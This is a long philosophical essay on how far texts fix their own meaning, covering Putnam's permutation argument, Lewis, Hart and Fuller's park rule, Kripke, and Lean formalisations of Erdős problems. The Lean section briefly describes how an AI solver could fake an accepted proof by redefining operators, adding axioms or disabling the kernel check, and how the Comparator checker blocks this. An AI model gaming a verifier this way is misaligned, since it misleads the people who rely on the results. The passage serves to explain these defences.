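Suppose "wooden" applies to a block whenever the block it replaced is made of wood, and "rests on" works in the same way. Then, in every possible arrangement of the blocks, each sentence has the same truth value under the new meanings as under the old ones. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam constructed a more elaborate case in which "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, yet "A cat is on a mat" keeps its ordinary truth value in every possible world.

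A permutation like this does little harm to a criterion. Someone who accepts an arrangement whenever "A rests on B" is true will accept the same arrangements under either interpretation, even though the words refer to different things.

The text stops sorting arrangements only if the interpretation may also change from one arrangement to the next, using whatever meanings make the text true. Suppose that all three blocks are metal and lie side by side on the floor. If "rests on" covers the pairs (red, green) and (green, blue), "wooden" covers red and green, and "A", "B" and "C" keep their ordinary referents, every sentence in the theory is true again. The text can be made true of every arrangement of three blocks in this way, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

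According to Lewis, the general result is that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. The exceptions are worlds with too few things in them and theories that contradict themselves. *Lewis on magnetism* stresses that the paradox concerns the truth of whole sentences, since Putnam's conclusion was that a theory that is ideal by human standards cannot be false.

Lewis reconstructs the argument as starting from a sensible view about how new words get their referents. A detective uses "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and the words in that description already refer to things. He can also introduce several names at once this way, for instance if he suspects a couple. But if people tried to introduce their whole vocabulary like this, they would have no older words to rely on. The only requirement left would be that their total theory come out true, and far too many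 interpretations would meet it. Lewis compared this to a joke in which a man answers a counterexample to his theory by saying that the critic has misunderstood him, because he intended there to be no counterexamples.

### "Just more theory"

The obvious reply is that something besides the theory ties its words to things. Perhaps a carpenter looked at the red block and wrote the label "A" because of what she saw, and this is why "A" refers to that block.

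Putnam answers that this explanation is "just more theory". We can add the sentence "A caused the label" to the text and treat the label as a fourth object, which the permutation leaves in place. "Caused" originally covered the pair (red, label), and after the permutation it covers (green, label). Since "A" now refers to the green block, the added sentence is still true. Putnam held that any other constraint would fail in the same way, because people have to state it in words, and those words can be reinterpreted too.

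Lewis thought this mixes up two requirements. One is that the sentence "A caused the label" must be true, which is easy to achieve by changing what "caused" means. The other is that the referent of "A" must actually have caused the label. The green block did not cause it, and changing the meaning of the word "caused" does not alter that.

Lewis admitted that this reply may never win the debate. Putnam can always ask what the words in the reply refer to, and any answer will consist of more words. But a person can be right without being able to win an argument under those rules. Lewis did learn from Putnam that people cannot fix what their words refer to by decision alone, because a decision about meaning is something they say or think, so it needs an interpretation too.

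### Candidates for the missing constraint

Lewis's own candidate, taken from a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, was that some referents are more eligible than others. Natural properties and things with clear boundaries make good referents. A cat is a better one than the cat-shaped region of miscellaneous matter that always follows a few steps behind it. In the blocks example, the permuted meaning of "wooden" covers one wooden block and one metal block but leaves out the other wooden one. It is a worse referent than the class of wooden things, so on this view the ordinary interpretation is the correct one. Once "rests on" has its ordinary meaning, the referents of the names are settled too, since only the red block rests on something that rests on something else.

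Eligibility is a matter of degree, and the right interpretation is the one that best balances it against the requirement that the theory come out true. This rules out the strangest interpretations, so a theory can be false again.

Lewis used the same idea to explain how a finite number of examples can establish a rule. Take a pupil who has only ever added numbers below 1,000. Her answers also fit "quadding", which gives the same results as adding unless either number is above some limit, in which case the answer is 5. Telling her to "go on in the same way" doesn't help unless something makes one continuation the same and the other different. For Lewis, adding is more natural because quadding needs an extra clause. A person can intend to quadd, but only by doing something special. Otherwise, they intend to add.

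Some critics thought that Putnam's problem arose only because he treated language as an encyclopedia and ignored conversation, where people know much about each other's intentions. Lewis agreed with the complaint but expected the problem to return for intentions. For example, someone born on a Tuesday would behave the same way whether they wanted a long life, or wanted a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they wanted to live for an even number of weeks. Observers rightly attribute the simpler desire, though the person's behaviour is consistent with both.

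Williams (2005) argues that the appeal to eligibility is well motivated but has severe limitations. The case of the tidy room illustrates one of them. Naturalness can eliminate absurd readings, but the tenant's reading and the landlord's are both simple combinations of two ordinary conditions, so it gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

In causal theories of reference, a word's history constrains what it refers to. In Saul Kripke's version, someone names a thing, and later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones. This explains how people can refer to a person or place about which nearly all their beliefs are false. Michael Devitt defended a theory of this kind against Putnam, and Lewis took from Devitt the point about losing the debate while being right.

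However, any use of a word has many causes. When the carpenter wrote "A", the causes included the block, its front surface, the light in the workshop and the person who planted the tree. Something has to determine which of them she named. Lewis thought that causal theories often work but not always, and preferred to put the causal connection into a description, such as "the thing that I learned to call by this name". He also argued that causation depends on laws, and laws on natural properties, so a causal constraint would need natural properties anyway. Past examples also cannot by themselves determine how a word applies to new cases. A child who learned "tidy" from forty rooms may have to apply it to a forty-first, which was not among the causes of what she learned.

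Putnam had earlier argued that other people and the world help to fix what a word covers. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), he said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, although his word "elm" referred to elms and not to beeches. He relied on other speakers who could tell them apart, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labour. Most people who wear gold rings likewise depend on someone else's ability to test for gold.

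The world also helps determine what a word refers to. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Nobody in 1750 could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam held that the English word "water" did not cover the other liquid even then, because English speakers used the word for whatever was of the same kind as the liquid in their own rivers.

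On this account, a person can state a criterion that they can't apply. A customer who orders a table "made of elm, with no beech in it" may be unable to tell an elm plank from a beech one. Her words still distinguish the two woods because a timber merchant can tell them apart and the trees really differ, so the distinction comes from neither the text nor the customer's mind.

The arrangement needs experts whom speakers are willing to follow, or a real difference that somebody can discover. It works well for "elm", "gold" and "water". Nobody has that kind of authority over "tidy", and no test could show that the landlord was right about the bin. The tenant might still defer to the landlord because the lease lets him decide, but this would be an agreement about whose reading to use.

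### What the text settles by itself

Even if these arguments are right, a text settles some things. The sentence "There are exactly three things" contains only logical words and a number definable in logic, so no rearrangement of referents makes it true of a world with four things. Rearranging referents also preserves a text's logical form, so it cannot turn a contradiction into a truth.

Some theories fix much more than a number. In 1888 Richard Dedekind proved this for arithmetic. His axioms amount to the following. Zero is a number, and it is not the successor of any number. Every number has exactly one successor, and different numbers have different successors. The last axiom, the principle of induction, is that if zero has a property, and the successor of any number with that property has it too, then every number has it. The system is "second-order" because induction covers all properties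 of numbers as well as the numbers themselves.

Any two collections that satisfy these axioms are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure. We can match the zero of one with the zero of the other, then their successors, then the successors of those, and so on. No two members get the same partner, because different numbers have different successors. By induction, every member of both collections gets a partner, because zero has one and the successor of any matched number is also matched.

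The axioms do not determine which objects the numbers are. The even numbers satisfy them too, if "successor" means "the result of adding two". But every sentence of arithmetic has the same truth value in both collections if "plus" and "times" are defined from successor in the usual way. The criterion "divides 360" depends only on those truth values.

Newman's objection still applies to anyone who uses the axioms to describe some other collection. Someone who claims that some relation on an infinite collection of stars satisfies the axioms is stating only how many stars there are. The objection doesn't harm arithmetic, because arithmetic's questions are only about the structure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, makes a related point about science. Knowledge that determines a structure up to isomorphism tells people how objects are related and is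 far from trivial, even though it leaves open which objects they are.

Dedekind's result assumes that "every property" really means every property. First-order logic cannot generalise over properties, so it replaces induction with a separate axiom for each property that a formula of the language can define. Other structures then satisfy the axioms too, including some with extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. A sceptic could insist on reading "every property" more narrowly, as first-order logic does.

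Putnam's own argument also assumes that some words keep their meanings. Lewis noted that it treats the vocabulary of first-order logic as fixed, and Robert Farrell objected that Putnam had no right to make that exception. If "every" and "not" were as open to reinterpretation as "wooden", even the sentence about exactly three things would not determine how many things there are.

Once the meanings of its logical words are fixed, a text can also connect its other terms. Suppose "tidy" and "clear" each stand for some sorting of the eight rooms, which gives 256 × 256 = 65,536 ways to interpret the two words together. The sentence "every tidy room is clear" rules out one of the four possible combinations of verdicts on each room, leaving 3^8 = 6,561 ways, or about a tenth. But "tidy" can still mean any of the 256 sortings, because "clear" might cover all eight rooms. If "clear" has its ordinary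 meaning and covers only the four rooms with a clear floor, every tidy room must be one of those four. That leaves 2^4 = 16 possible sortings for "tidy", including both the tenant's and the landlord's.

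## "No vehicles in the park": a rule read by people

Legal philosophers usually assume that words such as "clear" have their ordinary meanings, and ask how many cases those meanings settle. The standard example, from H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), is a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Hart thought the rule plainly applied to cars, but he was less sure about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars.

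He called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argued that there has to be a core, because people could not communicate in general terms unless each term had some standard instances that nobody doubts. In the penumbra, the word's meaning does not settle the case, and a judge has to add something.

A judge who looks only for what the earlier cases had in common can go wrong. In an example from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), a set of lecture notes, every earlier case involved a four-wheeled thing that runs on land and can carry a person, so the judge would ban wheelchairs and let helicopters land. Some of Hart's opponents concluded from cases like these that statutes settle very little. Hart replied that they were exaggerating, because a car is clearly a vehicle even if it is doubtful whether a bicycle is one.

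### Whether clear cases depend on purpose

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, challenged the idea of a core in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it an eyesore and appeal to the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck falls within the core or the penumbra, and thought nobody could say without considering what the rule is for.

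Fuller held that readers consult the rule's purpose even for an ordinary car, but so quickly that they don't notice. A noisy car has to stay out whether the council wanted a quiet park or a safe one. A bicycle is harder to decide, because it may endanger pedestrians but makes little noise. The truck on its pedestal is silent and harmless, so either purpose would let it in, even though anyone would call it a vehicle.

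Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man is waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning and has fallen asleep sitting upright. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled on a bench, but is still awake. Only the first man has slept in the station, yet most people would rather fine the second.

In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) defends the idea that language alone can settle cases. Fuller's examples show that the literal reading can give a bad result, but a reader who finds it silly to ban the memorial has already understood that the words ban it. Whether a judge may then set the words aside is a separate question, which legal systems can answer differently.

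There are also practical reasons to follow the words. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) summarises earlier work by Schauer, who argues that judges who apply the text decide faster and with fewer resources than judges who look for the best outcome. They may also make fewer mistakes overall, because working out the best outcome is hard. Legislators who disagree about aims can often still agree on a text, which lets everybody know what to expect.

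Hart and Fuller also seem to have disagreed about how people actually read rules, which experiments can test. In their first study, Struchiner and colleagues told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran around and barked at customers. The volunteers then judged cases in which the rule's wording conflicted with its purpose, such as a quiet dog in a handbag that everyone took for a teddy bear. Across four studies, both text and purpose affected whether people thought someone had broken a rule, but text had more influence. People gave weight to how blameworthy the person being judged was when they answered spontaneously, and kept closer to the text when they had to reason analytically.

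A rule's purpose can also change what people take its words to cover. In *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation*, Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues showed 200 people rules such as "No electronic devices are allowed in the theater", each with pictures of twelve objects. Participants picked the objects that would break the rule or, if the rule required something instead of forbidding it, the objects that would satisfy it. Some saw only the rule, while others also read why the managers had made it, for example because light or noise might distract the audience.

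For about 72% of the objects, the stated purpose made little difference. A tablet computer counted as an electronic device whatever the managers were worried about. A torch was a doubtful case, and people selected it most often when the managers were worried about light. A candle also gives off light, but hardly anyone selected it under any condition.

Most of these results fit Hart's view that purpose matters mainly in borderline cases. However, people selected a portable stereo, which is plainly an electronic device, less often when the managers had given a reason other than noise. Purpose therefore affected a clear case, as with Fuller's truck, though to a lesser degree. The 72% does not show how often purpose would matter in real disputes, because the researchers chose the pictures, and about half showed clear members of the category.

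Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, reached a similar conclusion about the park rule by a different method. They showed people two objects at a time and asked which was the better example of a vehicle, which was the worse violation of the sign, or which would be the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the rule's wording and the intention behind it influenced which violations people thought worse.

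### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in "Verifiability" (1945) that no definition of an everyday term can remove its penumbra completely. If he is right, a council can't do so by defining "vehicle" carefully. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. The substance would meet the old definition of gold. But the people who wrote that definition had never considered such radiation, and chemists might reasonably refuse to call the substance gold.

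Waismann called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over small piles of sand. Chemists do not hesitate over the gold they encounter, but "gold" still has open texture because they may one day find something that makes them hesitate.

Suppose that in 1958 the council had defined a vehicle as a machine on wheels that carries people or goods. In 1959 an experimental hovercraft, which had no wheels, crossed the English Channel. The council could add "or on a cushion of air", but that would only cover a machine that already exists. A definition with ten yes-or-no features can distinguish at most 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of object. An eleventh feature that nobody thought of splits each kind in two, and the definition treats both halves the same, whether or not the council would have wanted that.

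Waismann made an exception for mathematics. The lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely, so no later discovery can reveal a property that the description left open.

Hart adopted the term in *The Concept of Law* (1961) and applied it to purposes as well. A council that bans vehicles for the sake of peace and quiet has not yet decided how much quiet to give up so that children can use electric toy cars. It has to decide that when the case comes up. This is a problem for Fuller too, since a judge who turns from the words to the purpose may find that nobody fully worked out the purpose.

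### How people sort the cases

Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, measured how much readers agree about the word "vehicle" and how well other texts can replace their knowledge of it. In his largest experiment on this word alone, 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public each gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of 25 objects.

Tobia randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group used their ordinary concept of a vehicle to answer questions such as "Is a wooden canoe a vehicle?" Another group used a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something" or "an agent of transmission". Tobia told them that this definition was for an invented word, "ailac", so that they could not rely on what they already knew about vehicles.

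The remaining group worked from a corpus, a large collection of texts that researchers search for patterns of use. These participants saw a list of words that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric", "motor" and "driver", and some sentences from news reports. Tobia again replaced "vehicle" with "ailac".

Of the judges who used their ordinary concept of a vehicle, all counted a bus as one, 83% a horse-drawn carriage, about half a canoe and 8% a pair of crutches. With the dictionary definition, 32% accepted the crutches, nearly all accepted the canoe, and most accepted a baby carrier worn on the shoulders. With the corpus data, only 68% accepted the bus and 25% the carriage, while 81% rejected an aeroplane, which most judges using the ordinary concept accepted.

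If we take the majority answer of the judges using their ordinary concept as correct, judges with the definition were wrong about 30% of the time, and so were judges with the corpus data. The two groups erred in different directions. The definition covers nearly everything that carries anything, and it has no exception for crutches or baby carriers because speakers don't need one. The corpus data mostly reflect what people write about, which is cars. Both groups had far more text than the single word "vehicle", but that text was a worse guide to what counts as a vehicle than the word is for someone who already knows English.

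Real judges who open a dictionary do know the word, so their error rate may be lower. Thomas Lee and Stephen Mouritsen, who advocate corpus methods in law, also object in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that the survey ignores context. In *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, Gries (2025) proposes extracting more from the same kind of evidence with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. One of his two models is based on American texts from the 1950s, the decade of Hart's example.

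Legal training made very little difference. Judges, law students and the public gave very similar answers, and the judges split as evenly as everyone else over the canoe. So "vehicle" is unlike "elm", where the division of linguistic labour lets other speakers defer to a specialist.

The judges' answers also let us calculate how often two readers would agree. If a fraction *p* of readers accept an object, two readers picked at random give it the same verdict with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

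| Object | Judges who call it a vehicle | Chance that two judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 100% | 100% |
| Horse-drawn carriage | 83% | 72% |
| Canoe | about 50% | about 50% |
| Crutches | 8% | 85% |

On average, two judges agree on 77% of these verdicts, compared with 50% if they decided by tossing coins. The figure would be higher if the list had more items like the bus and fewer like the canoe. Each percentage comes from only about thirty judges, so the calculation is rough.

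Two judges are less likely to agree on a whole sorting than on any single object in it. If a judge's verdicts on different objects are independent, two judges agree on all four objects with probability 1 × 0.72 × 0.5 × 0.85, or about 31%.

In David Turner's online game *No Vehicles in the Park*, players see the rule and some instructions for interpreting it, then decide whether someone has broken it in each of a longer list of cases. Dan Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, analysed the answers of 36,902 players, most of them readers of the technology forum Hacker News, and found 9,432 different sets of answers. The most common set came from 11.7% of players, and the next two from 8.5% and 6.5%. The second and third sets differed only over a Second World War tank that no longer runs and forms part of a memorial, almost exactly the case Fuller had raised against Hart.

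The chance that two random players agree on everything is the sum of the squares of each set's share. The three most popular sets contribute 0.117² + 0.085² + 0.065² ≈ 0.025. No other set had much more than 1% of the players, so the rest add at most about 0.007. Two players therefore gave identical answers roughly 3% of the time.

The players still matched at least 400 times as often as they would have by chance. Thirteen yes-or-no questions allow only 8,192 sets of answers, so there must have been at least fourteen questions, and two people tossing coins would match at most once in 16,384 attempts. Luu gives a much lower figure for average agreement, about 0.01%, because he averages over sets of answers, so a set that one person chose counts as much as a set that 4,300 people chose.

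Many players thought the answers were obvious, and some pointed out that most questions had a clear majority. But a majority on every question doesn't mean that any player agreed with the majority on all of them. Suppose three players answer three questions, and each says "no" to a different question and "yes" to the other two. The majority answer to every question is "yes", but no player answered "yes" to all three.

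### Why past use leaves the next case open

The agreement about buses needs explaining as much as the disagreement about canoes. A park warden who has turned away cars, vans and motorcycles for years might one day meet her first delivery robot. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that her past use of "vehicle" does not determine what it would be to go on using the word in the same way, though that seems to be all she has to do. His own example was addition, and Lewis's "quadding" is a version of it.

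If there are ten kinds of object the warden has never had to judge, there are 1,024 ways to sort them as vehicles or non-vehicles, and each is consistent with everything she has done so far. A sceptic could claim that by "vehicle" she has always meant "vehicle other than a delivery robot". Every car she turned away fits this description too.

The warden might answer that she had a formula in mind, such as "a machine that carries people or goods". But her past use of "machine" and "carries" is also consistent with many continuations. If she explains those words with another formula, the same problem arises for the words in it. Kripke took this argument from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which describes a paradox in which any action can agree with a rule on some interpretation. Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein accepted the paradox, since he immediately called it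 a misunderstanding.

Kripke argued that even someone who knew everything about the warden's past thoughts and behaviour would find nothing there that makes one continuation correct and the others incorrect. The sceptic's point therefore goes beyond the possibility that she misremembers what she meant.

Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, relies on the community. He gave up looking for a fact about the warden alone. Other speakers treat her as meaning "vehicle" if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when they differ. This practice gives the words "right" and "wrong" a use they would not have if each person followed rules privately.

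The main difficulty is that the community has also judged only a finite number of cases. Simon Blackburn made this objection in "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984). If one person's past use leaves the next case open, the combined past use of a million people seems to leave it open too. Canoes raise a further problem, because half the community would correct the other half.

Another answer appeals to dispositions, meaning what a person would do in situations that have not arisen. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Likewise, it may have been true ten years ago that the warden would have turned away a delivery robot. If so, something about her did go beyond the cases she had met.

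People are also disposed to make mistakes, which is a problem for this answer. On a foggy night the warden might take a distant car for a park bench and leave it alone. If she means by "vehicle" whatever she is disposed to apply the word to, then distant cars in fog are not vehicles in her sense, and she has made no mistake. Defenders can restrict the account to good conditions, with enough light and time to think, but they have to say which conditions are good without choosing those in which she gets the right answer. The later experiments by Struchiner and colleagues suggest that the choice of conditions matters in practice. People gave the text different weight in spontaneous and analytic judgments, and the experiments don't determine which kind of judgment reveals what people mean by a rule.

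Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but whichever side is right, people who write criteria depend on readers to apply them as the writers would. Extra wording cannot guarantee this, because readers have to interpret that wording too. Similar upbringings and needs make agreement likely for things that resemble familiar examples, and less likely for things that don't, such as canoes.

### Who supplies the content, and when

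Lawmakers can choose how much to leave to later readers. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), analysed this choice in terms of cost. In his terms, lawmakers work out the content of a rule before people act, while a court works out the content of a standard afterwards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, so the court only has to find out how fast the driver was going. If the law instead says "do not drive at an excessive speed", which is a standard, the court also has to decide what speed would have been excessive on that road.

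Rules generally cost more to write than standards but less to use. People who want to obey a standard have to predict what a court will decide, or pay a lawyer to do it. The court then has to work out what the standard requires, because the lawmakers left that open. Kaplow's main conclusion was that rules tend to be cheaper when similar cases come up often, and standards when such cases are rare.

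Suppose, with made-up figures, that it takes three hours to decide properly whether an object should be allowed in the park, whoever does it, and five minutes to look an object up on a list. If bicycles cause 500 disputes, putting them on the list takes 3 hours and applying it takes about 42, for a total of 45. Deciding each dispute from scratch takes 1,500 hours. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anybody ever brings a canoe, putting canoes on the list takes three hours for certain, while waiting until someone brings one takes 0.3 hours on average.

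A court can also turn a standard into a rule if its decision about the first bicycle binds later courts, although the first cyclist still has to act before anyone has decided. If looking up that decision also takes five minutes, the 500 disputes take about 45 hours in total, the same as with a list.

Hart's rule is part rule and part standard, if the two are distinguished by who gives them content and when. It works as a rule for cars and buses, because visitors and judges can predict the verdict, but more like a standard for canoes, because somebody has to decide after the canoe has arrived. English speakers, rather than the council, had already settled that cars are vehicles, so the council could exclude them with a short sign.

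The timing also affects who decides. Before the event, the council decides, and it can consult residents but has to imagine the objects. After the event, the decision falls to a warden, a court, or a language model told to apply a principle. Whoever decides then can examine the actual truck and its pedestal, but may have aims that the council did not share. The council can keep more of the decisions for itself by listing more objects, at three hours each, but it cannot list them all because of open texture.

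## Open mathematical problems stated for a proof assistant

Waismann exempted mathematics from open texture, and mathematicians can now have a machine apply their definitions. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language.

A theorem statement in Lean works as a correctness criterion for the proofs that people or AI systems submit. Lean accepts a submission only if it proves the statement, and two copies of Lean do not give different verdicts, as the judges did about canoes. Even so, AI systems have recently solved a number of open problems as worded without answering the question the mathematician meant to ask.

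### A statement and the library behind it

A statement in Lean can be very short:

```
theorem down_and_up (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, so the claim is that subtracting 1 from any natural number and then adding 1 gives the same number. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that a solver has to replace with a proof.

No solver can prove the claim, because it is false in Lean. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction on them never goes below 0. So 0 − 1 is 0, and adding 1 gives 1 instead of 0. If we replace ℕ with ℤ, the symbol for the integers, the minus sign stands for ordinary subtraction and the claim becomes true.

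In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so 1 / 2 * 2 is 0 in ℕ but 1 in ℚ, the rational numbers. Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, so division by zero is defined to give 0. Authors therefore don't have to prove that a divisor is not zero whenever they write a fraction, but "x / x = 1 for every rational number x" is false, because 0 / 0 is 0.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and several universities about a public collection of problems in Lean, describes an ambiguity that these conventions create. If a problem asks for the value of 1 / 2 * 2 without fixing the kind of number, Lean determines the kind only after a solver supplies an answer. Lean would then accept either the natural number 0 or the rational number 1. The collection therefore fixes the kind of number in advance.

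Some of these meanings come from Lean itself, and most of the others come from Mathlib, the largest library of formal mathematics. A statement about primes or graphs uses Mathlib's definitions of those words, which are built from simpler definitions and ultimately from the rules of Lean's logic and three standard axioms. One is the axiom of choice, another makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and the third lets authors treat equivalent objects as one. A Lean statement is therefore short only for an interpreter that already has the library, as GULLIBLE was short only for someone with the code book.

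### Checking a proof without trusting its author

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks every step of a finished proof but not whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. This matters when submissions come from an AI system that gets credit for each accepted proof.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test built from 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. An AI system solves an item by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Five systems tried, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%.

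A proof counts only if it passes Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the submitted theorem's statement, and every definition the statement depends on, to be identical to those in a trusted copy.

The small theorem about *n* shows why the definitions have to match. A solver could keep the theorem's wording but redefine "+" and "−" so that each returns the number on its left. The claim would then reduce to *n* = *n*, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof. Lewis's "everything is F" relied on the same freedom to choose what terms mean, which Comparator takes away from the solver.

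The chain of definitions ends in a running program, whose result on a given proof stays the same whatever anyone takes the symbols to refer to. This is a reply to an objection Putnam might raise, that the trusted definitions are just more theory, as open to reinterpretation as the rest.

A dishonest submission could also assume the result as a new axiom, leave in a `sorry` or switch off the kernel's check. Comparator allows only the three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in. That trust is not always safe, since *Formal Conjectures* mentions a discussion among Lean users of a kernel flaw, now fixed, that a false proof could have exploited.

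These safeguards protect the trusted copy, so the result is only as good as the question in that copy. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their statements from the Formal Conjectures collection and generated the other 18 with software. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, compared each of those 18 with the original. Where a problem contained several candidate questions, they picked the one that best captured its "spirit".

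### Four Erdős problems

Problem 124 on Bloom's website concerns sums of powers of some whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, subtracting 1 from each and adding the reciprocals gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Whenever the total for a set of bases is at least 1, can we write every sufficiently large number as a sum of powers of those bases, using each power of each base at most once?

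The problem's difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. In the easier version, exponents start at 0, so each base supplies a 1. In the harder version, which Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed in 1996, exponents start at 1 or higher, and the bases must have no common factor. Without the common-factor condition, the bases could all be even, making every sum even. Erdős left this condition out in two 1997 problem collections, and the statement could then be true only if 1 is allowed as a power.

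The easier version has a short proof. List all the powers in increasing order, including repeats. If no number on the list exceeds the sum of the smaller ones by more than 1, every whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. Take any number *x* on the list. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of a base *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The reciprocals 1/(*d* − 1) total at least 1, so over all the bases these sums come to at least *x* − 1, which means *x* exceeds the sum of the smaller numbers by at most 1.

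If exponents start at 1 instead of 0, the number 1 is no longer available as a power of each base, and the argument fails. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, no sum equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. Burr and his co-authors proved that only finitely many positive integers are missed for these three bases, but the general question is much harder.

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, on a formal version of Erdős Problem 124, and it found a proof by itself. The result prompted *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn 2025), a discussion on a forum for Lean users. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm that the Lean statement was correct before anyone got excited. Bloom replied that the proof answered a question Erdős had asked in print, but that this question was the easier of two versions of the problem. He speculated that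 Erdős had meant to ask the harder one and had miswritten it.

The easier and harder questions in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* look very similar in Lean. The easier statement uses sums of powers from exponent 0 upwards, and the harder one replaces the 0 with a nonzero *k*.

Problem 728 is about how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! without remainder, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × ... × *n*. The claim in an early Lean version was that, for any positive numbers ε and *C*, some *a*, *b* and *n* meet this condition with *a* and *b* both greater than ε*n* and *a* + *b* greater than *n* + *C* log *n*.

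The literal statement is true but trivial. For any ε below 2, we can take *n* = 1, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Then *a*! × *b*! is 12, which divides 1! × 4! = 24, and *C* makes no difference because log 1 is 0. For larger ε, any two consecutive numbers above ε work as *a* and *b*.

The source had omitted an upper bound on *a* + *b* and a restriction to small values of ε. The corrected Lean version requires *a* + *b* to lie between *n* + *C* log *n* and *n* + *C*′ log *n*, for any *C*′ greater than *C*. When *n* is 1, both bounds equal 1, so no value of *a* + *b* lies between them, and the trivial answer fails.

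In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) recounts how people settled on the question. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The wording on Bloom's website was still vague, and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. Forum participants decided that the proof was only a partial result and agreed on which version of the problem mattered. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version, and Aristotle had a formal proof by 6 January.

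The theorem in Sothanaphan's write-up also keeps *a* and *b* below (1 − ε)*n*. This excludes another easy solution, setting *a* equal to *n*, which makes the two products the same number. Sothanaphan calls 728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own, though *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as minor and within reach of known methods. Both of Aristotle's proofs were formal, and people on a forum, rather than Lean, decided that only the later one solved the problem.

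The difficulty in problem 741 is a single word. Suppose the sums of pairs of numbers from a set have positive density. Can we always split the set into two parts so that the sums of pairs within each part also have positive density?

The density of a set is, roughly, the share of whole numbers that belong to it. To find it, we count the members up to some number *N*, divide by *N*, and let *N* grow. For the even numbers, the share approaches 1/2. For the numbers with an odd number of digits (1 to 9, 100 to 999, and so on), it never settles. It is 909/999, or 91%, at *N* = 999, falls to 909/9,999, or 9%, at *N* = 9,999, and then climbs again. The share keeps swinging between levels near 10/11, the set's upper density, and 1/11, its lower density, so the set has no exact density.

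Problem 741 uses "density" in both its assumption and its conclusion, so changing the word's meaning changes both, and an answer for one meaning may not hold for another. According to a note by Adamczewski and Bloom, the AI agent AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The question is still open for lower density.

The same agent had tried all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures collection and resolved nine. These nine belonged to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously resolved. The other three were problem 741, a problem with one of its three parts still open, and a problem for which the agent had settled only a variant.

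The attempt to state problem 978 formally improved the original statement. The problem is whether, for a polynomial *f* of degree *k*, infinitely many of the values *f*(*n*) are "(*k* − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides them.

If *k* is 3, the power is 1, so no prime may divide *f*(*n*). Only the values 1 and −1 qualify, and a cubic polynomial takes them only finitely many times. If *k* is 6, some polynomials fail for a different reason. The product of six consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 720, and therefore of 16, which is 2⁴. Adding a fixed multiple of 16 to the product gives another multiple of 16, so no value of such a polynomial is free of fourth powers.

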